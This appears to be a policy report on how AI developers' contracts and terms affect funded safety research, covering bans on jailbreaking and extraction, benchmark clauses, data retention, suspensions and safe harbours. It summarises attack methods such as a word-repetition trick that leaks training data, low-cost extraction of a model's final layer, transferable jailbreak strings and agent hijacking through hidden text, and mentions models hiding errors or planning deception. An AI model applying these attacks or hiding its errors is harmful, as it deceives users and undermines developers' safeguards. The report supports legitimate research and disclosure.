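| OpenAI | No models that compete with its products | Banned, including attempts to copy a model through its answers | Banned | Some private classifiers; work that OpenAI supports |
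| Anthropic | No competing models; the usage policy covers training any AI model | Banned | Banned if the aim is harmful output | Work that Anthropic authorises |
| Google | No models that compete with its services | Banned, including extraction of weights or underlying data | Banned | Google may make exceptions for scientific work |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Allowed, but the name of a released model must begin with "Llama" | Users already have the weights | Banned | None stated for research |

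All four also ban harmful content, such as malware, fraud, sexual material involving children and instructions for weapons. A contract can make an exception for some of this, but not for material that is illegal to produce.

In Anthropic's clause, "except as expressly approved by Anthropic" comes after the ban on competing products and before the ban on reverse engineering, so approval may apply only to the first ban. OpenAI's January 2024 usage policies allowed people to bypass its safeguards with its support, as in red-teaming (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), or in connection with its sharing and publication policy. Researchers relying on this exception would need to check that the current policies still include it.

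An award of credits doesn't lift these bans by itself, and most of the exceptions require the developer's permission. A developer that can refuse permission for a study doesn't need to block the paper, and a refusal is harder for outsiders to notice because there is no paper.

### Studies the bans could block

**Training on outputs.** Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. In 2023, Stanford's Alpaca project trained a small open model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The team barred commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' outputs to develop competing models. A laboratory might use the same method to test whether an unwanted behavior, such as flattering users, passes from one model to the next.

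Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives a safety reason for the ban. A company that copies a model's abilities may release them without equally strong safeguards, making it easier for people to misuse them in biology or cybersecurity. There is also an obvious commercial reason, since copying a model costs a fraction of developing the original. But the attacks Anthropic describes are covert, industrial-scale campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. A doctoral student who trains a small model on 20,000 answers and says so in advance poses a much smaller risk.

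The student still has to guess whether the small model "competes". OpenAI's ban has a "Permitted Exception", which the company's November 2023 business terms set out in more detail. Customers could use outputs to train models that classify or organise data, provided they did not distribute those models or sell access to them. If that condition still applies, a laboratory could train a classifier to recognise deceptive answers and publish its accuracy, but could not release the classifier for others to check.

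Sharing the training data is also risky, because Anthropic forbids customers to support others' attempts to build competing models. Publishing 50,000 Claude answers for replication probably isn't "support", but a cautious contracts office might want Anthropic to confirm that.

**Reverse engineering.** In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, spent less than $20 to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models by sending them carefully chosen requests. OpenAI's business terms forbid "model extraction or stealing attacks", which describes the experiment almost exactly. The ban protects trade secrets and expensive models. However, Carlini's team warned the affected developers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces, so in this case the research helped protect the secrets.

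Memorisation research tests whether a model can reproduce passages from its training data, which may include private details or copyrighted text. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes began to produce training data instead, and they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 of requests. Developers ban extraction to protect personal data and to stop people from collecting answers in bulk, but researchers can't measure this kind of leak without extracting some of the data.

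Bans on automated access can affect even routine studies. OpenAI's *Education Terms* forbid users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", so a researcher who uses a script to put 500 survey questions to ChatGPT could be in breach. Anthropic has likewise restricted automated access to its consumer service, except for people who use an API key. A researcher with a free subscription may therefore also need API credits, and the API may not behave like the consumer product.

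**Bypassing safeguards.** In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere showed that text strings designed to defeat the safeguards of open models also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. To show this, they had to attack the commercial products. Developers have good reason to prohibit such attacks in general. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes attempted misuse ranging from fraud to cyberattacks, sometimes through stolen customer credentials. An attacker could easily claim to be doing research, so it is reasonable to ask researchers to identify themselves first.

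To measure how much a model would help a scammer, researchers have to ask it for scams. If a usage policy forbids requests for harmful content whatever their purpose, researchers can test only whether the model refuses, and a refusal rate doesn't show how useful its answers are when it doesn't refuse.

A funded project can deal with all five bans in one clause:

> For the Project, the Researchers may try to bypass the safeguards of the Funder's models, reverse engineer those models, extract memorised data, request prohibited content that is lawful to produce, and train models on outputs. They must follow the security plan in Schedule 1. This clause prevails over the terms of service and usage policy.

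The last sentence is essential because a general right to do research may not override a specific ban. The clause gives permission under the contract, but protection from suspension and lawsuits, often called a safe harbour, requires separate terms.

### Limits on publishing benchmark results

Some software licences include a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish performance tests without the seller's consent. The clause is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 he and two colleagues published a benchmark of database systems in which Oracle's product did badly. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, reportedly telephoned the head of DeWitt's department to demand that DeWitt be fired. Oracle then added the restriction to its licence, and other database companies copied it.

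The sellers argued that an outsider could configure a complicated product badly and publish an unfair result. That can happen, but a right to reply would deal with it. Under the clause, database researchers began disguising products with names like "DBMS-X". DeWitt himself co-wrote a 2009 paper that compared two named systems with a "DBMS-X" from a major vendor, presumably for this reason. Readers could learn that some commercial product was slow, but not which one.

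A New York court considered a similar restriction in *People v. Network Associates*. In 1999 the magazine *Network World* reviewed several firewalls, including one made by Network Associates. The company demanded a retraction, citing a notice that barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 the court prohibited the company from using the notice.

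The court found that the notice's reference to "rules and regulations" could mislead customers into thinking that some law or outside authority forbade reviews. It did not hold that every benchmark ban is invalid. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 goes further by voiding terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or "performance assessments". It might protect an individual researcher who clicked "accept", but a university that negotiated its contract would have a weaker case.

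Cohere bans benchmarking outright, and some other AI developers' bans on competing products might also cover it. That reading seems implausible for academic tests, since a university that publishes model rankings isn't building a rival model, but it is more plausible for a benchmark company that sells evaluation tools.

Cloud companies have tended to use milder conditions. Amazon's and Google's general cloud terms have allowed customers to publish benchmarks if they disclose the information needed to repeat them and let the company test the customers' own products in return. These terms improve on the DeWitt clause for most software, but they are a problem for AI benchmarks that rely on secret questions, because disclosing the questions would make them useless for future tests. A team that uses a model through a cloud service should ask for an exception that lets it keep such questions secret.

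Preview products can have stricter terms, as with Google Cloud's ban on disclosing some outputs. A sentence in the research agreement would settle the matter for any service:

> The Institution may publish the results of any test or comparison of the Funder's models, and need not disclose held-out questions or answers.

### How the form of access affects a finding

Even when the developer allows every kind of test, it controls how many a researcher can run and on which models. Suppose a study has 2,000 questions, words each in five ways and repeats each version ten times, for a total of 100,000 requests. With a limit of 50 requests a minute, the study would take about 33 hours, but with a limit of 1,000 a day it would take 100 days, by which time the developer may have released a new model.

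A low rate limit can make a model look safer without anyone intending it, because researchers may save time by asking each question only once and so miss rare behaviour. If a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of its answers to a question, asking once has a 2% chance of revealing it, while asking ten times has about an 18% chance.

A model can also become unavailable during a study. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model used in about a hundred papers. After researchers objected, OpenAI offered continued access through its Researcher Access Program. In June 2026 Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after releasing them, when the US government placed export controls on them. According to Techdirt, the government acted because of a jailbreak that Amazon had reported. A laboratory halfway through a comparison at the time would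 have had two incomplete sets of data. Anthropic could hardly have promised researchers uninterrupted access in that situation, and by September it was offering Fable 5 again.

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that could move users suspected of bad intentions to a less capable model. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it complicates jailbreak research. If the safeguard diverts 30% of a team's prompts, the published score combines results from two models. An agreement should therefore require the developer to record which model produced each answer and share that record with the team.

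Developers withhold some evidence from researchers entirely. Since its o1 model in 2024, OpenAI has generally shown users a summary of a model's written reasoning and withheld the original. Its stated reasons included keeping a commercial advantage and being able to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. A summary may be enough to check a calculation, but it is poor evidence on whether a model planned to deceive someone, because it may leave out any sentence that shows such a plan.

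Without the weights, a researcher also can't inspect the model's internal workings or keep a fixed copy of it. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues link Claude's ability to notice a pattern in DNA to particular signals inside the Mythos 5 model. All six authors work at Anthropic. A biologist elsewhere can check the DNA, but checking the claim about the signals requires access to the model's internals.

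These limits affect replication differently:

| Condition | Can others rerun the experiment? | Can others check the analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Low rate limit | Yes, slowly | Yes |
| Withdrawn or altered model | No | Yes, if the team saved and shared the outputs |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes, but only for visible behaviour | Only for visible behaviour |
| No access to weights | Yes for behaviour; no for internal mechanisms | Partly |
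| Ban on sharing outputs | Yes, if the model is still available | No |
| Withdrawn model and ban on sharing outputs | No | No |

The last combination is the worst, since readers have to take the paper on trust. A developer can't reasonably run every old model forever, so permission to share the outputs is probably the more useful thing to ask for. A university could request both:

> The Funder shall keep each model version used in the Project available for 12 months after publication, unless law or a serious safety risk prevents this. The Institution may share all prompts and outputs with anyone checking the Results, subject to reasonable precautions for dangerous material.

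### Data that developers supply and collect

Developers hold the best records of how people use AI. Anthropic acknowledges that without access to these records, outsiders have to choose between analyses the laboratories ran to answer their own questions and public datasets that lean towards casual use. Its pilot with three research groups improved on this, but Anthropic collected the data itself, so another university couldn't repeat the collection without Anthropic's help. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the conversations, but an independent auditor with supervised access could still check how the company sorted them into categories.

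Data also flows from researchers to the developer. The limits on training with business customers' data may not cover a professor's personal subscription. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) lists three cases in which the company uses consumers' chats: the user has allowed it, the user has joined a scheme such as its tester programme, or Anthropic has flagged the chat for safety review. In the last case, it may use the chat to train models for its safeguards team.

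That exception is likely to apply to jailbreak researchers, whose conversations look alarming by design. If Anthropic uses a new attack to improve its safeguards before the paper appears, users benefit, but readers may no longer be able to reproduce the attack. The team should save dated records and, where possible, do the work through an account with commercial terms.

A developer's storage of prompts can affect research even if the developer doesn't train on them. Some organisations have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* announced that from June 9, 2026 the company would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, even for those organisations. Anthropic argued that it could not detect some kinds of misuse otherwise. A hospital study that had promised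 patients no outside company would store their words would have had to change models or seek new consent.

In September Anthropic announced an alternative that stores the records in cloud systems the customer controls, and temporarily restored zero retention on two Fable models for eligible customers. By November 23 enterprise customers could keep the records themselves (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). The change shows that a developer can monitor for misuse without always holding the data. The offer is for enterprise customers, so a small laboratory may need to check whether it qualifies.

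### The Copenhagen dispute

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a finding in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme beside a long series of repeated DNA. This arrangement resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

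Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published the work but had discussed it with Claude while writing code and drafting manuscripts. Mestre also told the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı that Claude had access to parts of his Google Drive and Slack messages (*Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor*, 2026).

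Mestre first raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. He told CNN in October that the two findings were "essentially the same". But Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) notes that he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and said he could not prove it had used his work. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

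Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team had no access to those transcripts. Yoon and colleagues report that session records show Claude noticing the repeats as it read the DNA. Independent discovery is quite plausible, because most of the genetic data behind Mestre's work is public. Another scientist, Seth Shipman, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems".

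The records of the search can't rule out an influence from earlier training, however. Anthropic's denial is hard to reconcile with its privacy page, which allows training on consumers' chats with their permission. Anthropic may have meant only the model that ran the search. Mestre kept his research on a private account, and nobody seems to have reported its privacy setting. The page excludes raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, but includes text that a user copies into a chat. An answer about Mestre's account would have been more informative than a general denial.

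There is no sign of a funding agreement between Anthropic and Mestre's team. Mestre appears in the coverage as a user of Claude, so his account terms would have governed the data. The dispute is still relevant to funded researchers, who may give a developer the same kind of material and could end up competing with its scientists.

Mestre wants explicit consent instead of unclear defaults, a clear separation between data a model uses to answer and data that trains it, and controls that researchers can audit over which connected services an AI agent may reach. A grant agreement could include most of this:

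> The Funder shall not use the Researchers' prompts, files, connected accounts or unpublished Results to train models or for its own research. Its staff may read them only to investigate misuse or security problems. The Funder shall log all such access and show the log to the Institution on request.

A developer might ask to train its safeguards on jailbreaks that the research team reports. The team could allow this for the attacks only, once the paper is published or sooner if a fix is urgent.

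## Termination, suspended access and legal liability

A funder can stop a project without restricting publication, by ending payments or access to the model. The researcher keeps the right to publish but may have only an unfinished experiment to report.

### How support ends

| How support ends | What happens to the study | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | The money stops after a notice period | 90 days' notice and payment of costs the institution can't cancel |
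| Payment by milestone | The funder withholds an instalment until it accepts the work | Payment on delivery, whatever the findings |
| Discretionary renewal | The follow-up study never starts | Published criteria, a decision date and a panel outside the product team |
| Expiring credits | The unspent balance disappears, perhaps while the paper is under review | An expiry date some months after publication |
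| Suspended account | Experiments stop at once, and the team may lose its logs | Review by a person within days, and a right to export data |

Research contracts often include termination for convenience, a party's right to end the agreement without giving a reason. Coca-Cola's agreements with universities included it. A developer may have ordinary grounds for using it, such as a budget cut or a decision to drop the product being studied. But because the funder does not have to give a reason, a researcher who suspects that a finding caused the termination will struggle to prove it.

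The notice period matters most to the people on the payroll. Suppose a developer pays $5,000 a month for a doctoral student and ends the agreement with eight months left. With 30 days' notice, the university has to find $35,000 or take the student off the project. American universities therefore often ask sponsors to cover commitments they can't cancel. A fuller clause would also protect access and publication:

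> Either party may end this Agreement on 90 days' written notice. The Funder shall pay all costs up to the end date and all commitments that the Institution cannot cancel, including student support to the end of the academic year. The Institution keeps its access to the Funder's models for six months after the end date to finish and check the Results. Its right to publish survives termination.

The risk in a milestone clause usually comes from a single subjective adjective. If the last 30% of a grant is due when the funder receives a "satisfactory" report, the funder can withhold the payment by calling an unwelcome report unsatisfactory. The contract should instead list what the report must contain, such as the number of models tested and a description of the method.

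Developers' public terms give them a lot of freedom to end or suspend support. For example, Anthropic can cancel AI for Science, and OpenAI can suspend research credits. Applicants for OpenAI's cybersecurity grants accept the terms, including the termination section, when they submit a proposal, before they know whether they will receive any money.

### What a lost renewal costs

Renewal is the hardest of these to fix by contract, because few funders will promise to pay for work they haven't seen. A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much pressure renewal can create.

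Suppose a team has a $300,000 grant that is due for renewal, and has found that the funder's model hides its errors from users. The team thinks that publishing this would lower its chance of renewal from 70% to 50%. The expected cost of publishing is the fall in the chance multiplied by the value of the grant:

0.20 × $300,000 = $60,000

The result would be the same if the chance fell from 30% to 10%. The result is an average over the possible outcomes, since the team will get either the whole grant or none of it.

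If the team believes that a milder abstract would reduce the fall in its chance of renewal from 20 percentage points to 5, the milder abstract is worth $45,000 to it. This incentive depends on what the team believes about the funder, so it can exist even if nobody at the funder asks for the change or wants it. If the funder has not published its criteria for renewal, the team has little to base that belief on.

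The estimate leaves out several factors. A team with an even chance of replacing the grant elsewhere would face an expected cost of only $30,000, and a striking paper may attract other funders. But the team could also lose its model access, and its younger members may hope to work for the developer one day. The MIT researcher Shayne Longpre mentioned concerns about both lost accounts and future jobs in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*.

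A funder can reduce the pressure by committing several years of money at the start, or by letting outsiders decide on renewal. If an independent panel made the team expect a fall of only 2 points, the cost of publishing would be $6,000.

### Indemnities, caps and governing law

A laboratory might publish some of a model's answers to show that the model has memorised private data, and a person named in those answers might then sue the developer. If the laboratory has agreed to indemnify the developer against "any claim arising from use of the Services", as in Google's application terms, the developer could ask the laboratory to pay the legal bills and any damages, even though the developer's own model produced the answers.

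Software companies often cap their liability to a customer at whatever the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A researcher on free credits has paid nothing, so the cap may be close to zero. Many contracts also exempt indemnities from the cap, so the researcher could owe the developer an unlimited amount but recover almost nothing from it.

The governing-law clause sets which law applies, and a related clause sets where the parties must bring a dispute. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares five developers' terms from November 2025. Disputes with xAI go to Texas, and those with the Chinese developer DeepSeek go to Hangzhou. A researcher in Bath might find even a good case against either company too expensive to pursue.

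OpenAI's January 2026 terms for individual users required binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a court. According to ConductAtlas, users could opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Arbitration can be cheaper than a lawsuit, but it rarely creates a precedent, so a ruling that one jailbreak study was legitimate would do little to help other researchers. ConductAtlas also describes an indemnity that covers users' content and policy violations. In earlier versions of the terms, it applied only to businesses and organisations, so individuals may want to check the current wording.

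These clauses are a much greater burden for an individual than for a university. A university has lawyers and insurance, and it can refuse to sign, as the University of California did over Google's indemnity. State law often prevents public universities from giving open-ended indemnities, and they can cite this when negotiating with a developer. A doctoral student who clicks "accept" has none of these protections. A $40,000 legal bill would be a minor expense for a university but could exceed the student's annual income. Universities often defend employees who are sued over their work, but they may hesitate if the employee accepted terms without authority, and some students are not employees.

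The best protection is for the institution to sign, with a sentence that covers any online terms as well:

> Each party is responsible for its own acts. No Researcher is personally liable to the Funder under this Agreement or under any online terms accepted for the Project, except for deliberate wrongdoing.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

Someone who breaks a contract can normally be sued for the losses this causes, but a jailbreak study may not cause any. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that two American statutes worry researchers more. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over access to a computer "without authorization" or beyond what the owner authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical measures protecting copyrighted works. Some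 violations of either statute are crimes.

Researchers who merely break terms of service now face less legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2020 a federal court held that a plan to test job sites for discrimination using false accounts would not violate the act, even though the sites' terms forbade such accounts. The following year the Supreme Court read the act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, although it left open whether contract terms can ever define the limits of access.

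A suspension may bring back the risk of liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2016 an appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had broken the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A researcher who opens a second account after a ban is in a worse legal position than one who broke a rule on the first account, even if the experiment is identical.

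It is unclear whether persuading a model to ignore its safeguards counts as getting round a technical measure under section 1201. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption that would settle the matter. In October 2024 the office declined to recommend one, partly because it thought many of the researchers' difficulties, such as account bans, came from the platforms and not from the statute.

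The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue, and a study of bias or bad medical advice may not count as "security" research.

### Documented suspensions and threats

Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. Midjourney suspended the most accounts. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check what the researchers did or what reasons the companies gave. They also wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Their evidence comes from informal discussions with colleagues and leaves out researchers who were too worried to start a project.

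The paper does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. Southen and the psychologist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney's image generator could produce close copies of film stills and famous characters. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the replacement accounts cost hundreds of dollars in total. In its terms at the time, the company warned anyone whose knowing copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A company has some reason to discourage infringement, but producing the copies was the only way to show that the model could make them.

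When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, it supplied examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss parts of the case, alleging that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts that broke its terms. In 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims proceed. OpenAI did not sue the newspaper over the prompts, but memorisation researchers use similar ones and could reasonably take note that OpenAI called this hacking.

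A better-documented example comes from social media, and Longpre and colleagues treat it as a warning. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said the researchers had collected data without permission and that it was protecting privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. The commission publicly rejected the suggestion that its order required Facebook to disable the accounts.

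Some suspensions are probably mistakes. In *Help! Banned (API + everything)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user claims to have lost prepaid API credits and more than two years of conversations in a ban that OpenAI recognised as an error but had not reversed. The claim is unverified, but it illustrates that a ban can cut off access to records as well as to the model, which is why a team should keep its own copies of prompts and outputs.

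### Why developers want to keep the power to suspend

Developers see a lot of real abuse, and some of it looks like research. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that it linked to a pro-Russia influence operation. The operation used misattributed academic work and real researchers' names to promote a think tank, according to *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

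Developers may also have to act before they know what someone intends. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and the purpose of their biology work. One had reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Anthropic did not know whether the users wanted to make a pathogen, and the same work might have led to a vaccine. Waiting for proof would have made little sense, given the harm that could have followed if the suspicion was right.

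Developers can also argue that explaining a ban in detail helps attackers avoid the next one, and that promising not to suspend an account is risky because someone might steal its password.

These arguments strongly support a power to suspend accounts immediately. They are weaker support for permanent suspension without reasons or appeal. They are weaker still when the user is a funded researcher, because the developer already knows the researcher's name, employer and project, all of which the users in Anthropic's case had hidden. A developer that has approved a jailbreak study can mark the account in advance and call the laboratory when something looks wrong.

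### Two kinds of safe harbour

Safe harbours protect researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules, but many protect them only from lawsuits. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed separate commitments for legal protection and account access, because a researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose the account that the research depends on.

Under the proposed legal safe harbour, the developer would bring no claims under the two statutes and would waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. If someone else sued, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the developer would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to restrict research because it went against the company's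 interests.

In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or collecting their data, and keep dangerous details secret for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith. The promises would depend on what a researcher did, which could be examined afterwards, so a criminal could not gain protection simply by claiming to be a scientist. A company's promise also could not protect anyone from prosecution for producing illegal material.

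The authors suggested two ways to tell researchers from attackers. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers and give them access keys, or developers could review suspensions afterwards through an open appeals process. The first option would be quicker for a researcher at a large university. But the university would be responsible for misuse of its keys, so its lawyers might be stricter than the developer.

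More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

Longpre and a larger group extended the proposal in 2025 in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They borrowed more from software security, where people who find flaws have standard ways of reporting them. The paper called for a common form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that cover much more than security and include a safe harbour, and a central body to pass reports to everyone affected. The central body would help because a jailbreak that works on the funder's model often works on its rivals' models too, and the researcher's contract with the funder doesn't bind those companies.

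### What developers and others now promise

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety flaws, such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent at least half the time. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, except in occasional private campaigns that researchers have to apply to join. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) link to a form that ordinary users can use to appeal against enforcement.

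In its May 2026 bug bounty policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who make a good-faith effort "in our sole determination". Longpre and colleagues criticised similar wording two years earlier, although Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its rules. The promise does not mention accounts. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and Anthropic asks people to report them to a separate email address, so jailbreak researchers can't be sure that the promise applies to them.

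In the policy, Anthropic also asks researchers to tell nobody about a flaw until the company confirms in writing that they may, and it sets itself no deadline for doing so. OpenAI had a similar rule when it started its own bounty in 2023, but aimed to give permission within 90 days, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bounty, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise for organisations to adopt. Adopters agree not to sue or report good-faith researchers and exempt them from terms that would interfere with their research. The exemption gives a suspended researcher a good argument on appeal, but adopters don't promise to keep the account open. The statement also covers only the adopter's own systems. In its guidance, HackerOne advises organisations not to decide alone what counts as good faith and not to withdraw protection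 retroactively. Adoption is optional, and an adopter can still leave its models out of the programme.

The broadest promise is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers of the most advanced models agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access and to take no "legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing or publishing. "Technical" retaliation presumably includes suspending an evaluator's account.

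Evaluators may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant risk to public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as a finding whose publication would increase the danger.

The Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list.

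| Promise | Lawsuits | Accounts | Who judges good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | No legal action | Reasonable efforts not to penalise; appeal and reinstatement | Not the developer alone |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | No legal action | No promise | Anthropic |
| HackerOne's statement | No legal action | No promise | Ideally both sides |
| EU Code | No legal retaliation | No technical retaliation | Five written conditions; no named judge |

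Even the EU Code leaves gaps in a funded researcher's protection. Its promise appears to cover evaluators whom the developer has selected under published criteria, so a professor with an ordinary account may not qualify. Declining to renew a grant is also arguably neither legal nor technical action. The researcher would still need protection in the grant agreement.

The disclose.io project offers *Safe Harbor*, a free model clause that anyone can attach to an existing policy. It covers lawsuits and terms of service for "vulnerability research", so an AI laboratory would have to widen the subject and add accounts. A version for a research agreement might be:

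> The Funder shall not sue, report or suspend any Researcher for work within the Project's security plan. The Funder may pause an account at once to prevent serious harm, but shall give a general reason within one working day and let the Researchers export their data. A person outside the Funder's product and communications teams shall review the pause within five working days. If the Researchers kept to the plan, the Funder shall restore the account and any lost credits, and extend the Project by the length of the pause.

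## Evidence on whether contract terms suppress findings

Whether contract terms suppress findings involves three questions: how common restrictive clauses are, how often funders use them, and whether they change what researchers publish. A funder may put a right to approve publications in every contract and never use it, but researchers who know about the clause may soften their papers anyway. A funder without such a clause may get the same result by hinting that the next grant depends on what the researchers publish.

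Most of the research concerns drug and food companies, and it says much more about how common the clauses are than about their effects.

### How common the clauses are

In 2005 Michelle Mello and two co-authors published a survey that asked the administrators who negotiate clinical-trial contracts at American medical schools which terms they would accept. They approached 122 institutions, and 107 took part. More than 85% of the administrators said they would refuse a clause letting the sponsor decide whether to publish. But half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 41% would let the sponsor stop investigators from sharing data with others after the trial.

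An administrator's stated standards may differ from what the university signs, so other researchers have read the trial documents. Each trial has a protocol, a plan that an ethics committee approves in advance and that often includes the publication terms. *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined Danish protocols from two periods. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) used a much larger sample from three countries. The newest of these studies, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller and colleagues, 2021), relied on freedom of information requests. The table's percentages for the 2004 protocols come from *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"*, a 2006 Health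 Care Renewal blog post on the Danish study.

| Study | Trials | Restrictions in the documents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues, older sample | 44 company-initiated trials approved in Denmark in 1994–95 | Sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript in 22; other limits in 18 | Includes only trials that led to a publication |
| Gøtzsche and colleagues, newer sample | 44 approved in Denmark in 2004 | Ownership or approval in 61%; other limits in 32% | Too early to check the resulting papers |
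| Kasenda and colleagues | 647 with industry involvement, approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada in 2000–03 | 456 mentioned a publication agreement; 393 of those let the company review or reject papers | Counts review and rejection together |
| Paludan-Müller and colleagues | 42 with industry involvement, approved in Denmark in 2012–13 | Explicit limits on publication in 30 | Small sample, and some documents were unclear |

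The 86% in the third row combines companies' rights to reject trial papers with their rights to review them, so it includes harmless rights to comment and does not show how often companies could veto a paper. Kasenda and colleagues first recorded the two rights separately, but merged them because the protocols' wording was so ambiguous. The 2021 study is more informative about vetoes. In 31% of its trials, the sponsor could comment and the investigators had to comply, which amounts to an approval right.

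Restrictions were much more common when a company ran the trial. In Kasenda and colleagues' sample, the company could review or reject papers in 92% of the company-sponsored trials whose protocols mentioned an agreement. The figure was 26% when academics were the formal sponsors and a company only helped, for example by supplying the drug. The 2021 study found explicit limits in 29 of 32 fully industry-sponsored trials, but in only one of ten that were partly sponsored. A professor who uses a developer's credits for their own project is probably more like the academics who ran their own trials, while an evaluation that a developer commissions is more like a company's trial.

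Readers of the papers rarely learn about the restrictions. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 papers to protocols whose publication agreements they could read, and 197 didn't mention the agreement. In another 25, the authors' statement suggested that they were free to publish, but 18 of the matching protocols contained a restriction.

Outside clinical trials, a Carnegie Mellon study in the 1990s examined agreements at joint university–industry research centres. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, reports that 35% of the agreements let the sponsor delete information from a paper, 53% let it delay publication, and 30% allowed both. Therefore, 58% allowed at least one.

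### Coca-Cola's agreements

*Always read the small print* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) examined the terms of Coca-Cola's research contracts and how the company behaved under them. Between 2015 and 2018, the campaign group U.S. Right to Know sent 129 freedom of information requests about Coca-Cola's links with public institutions. The 87,013 pages it received included five research agreements, two with Louisiana State University and one each with the University of South Carolina, the University of Toronto and the University of Washington.

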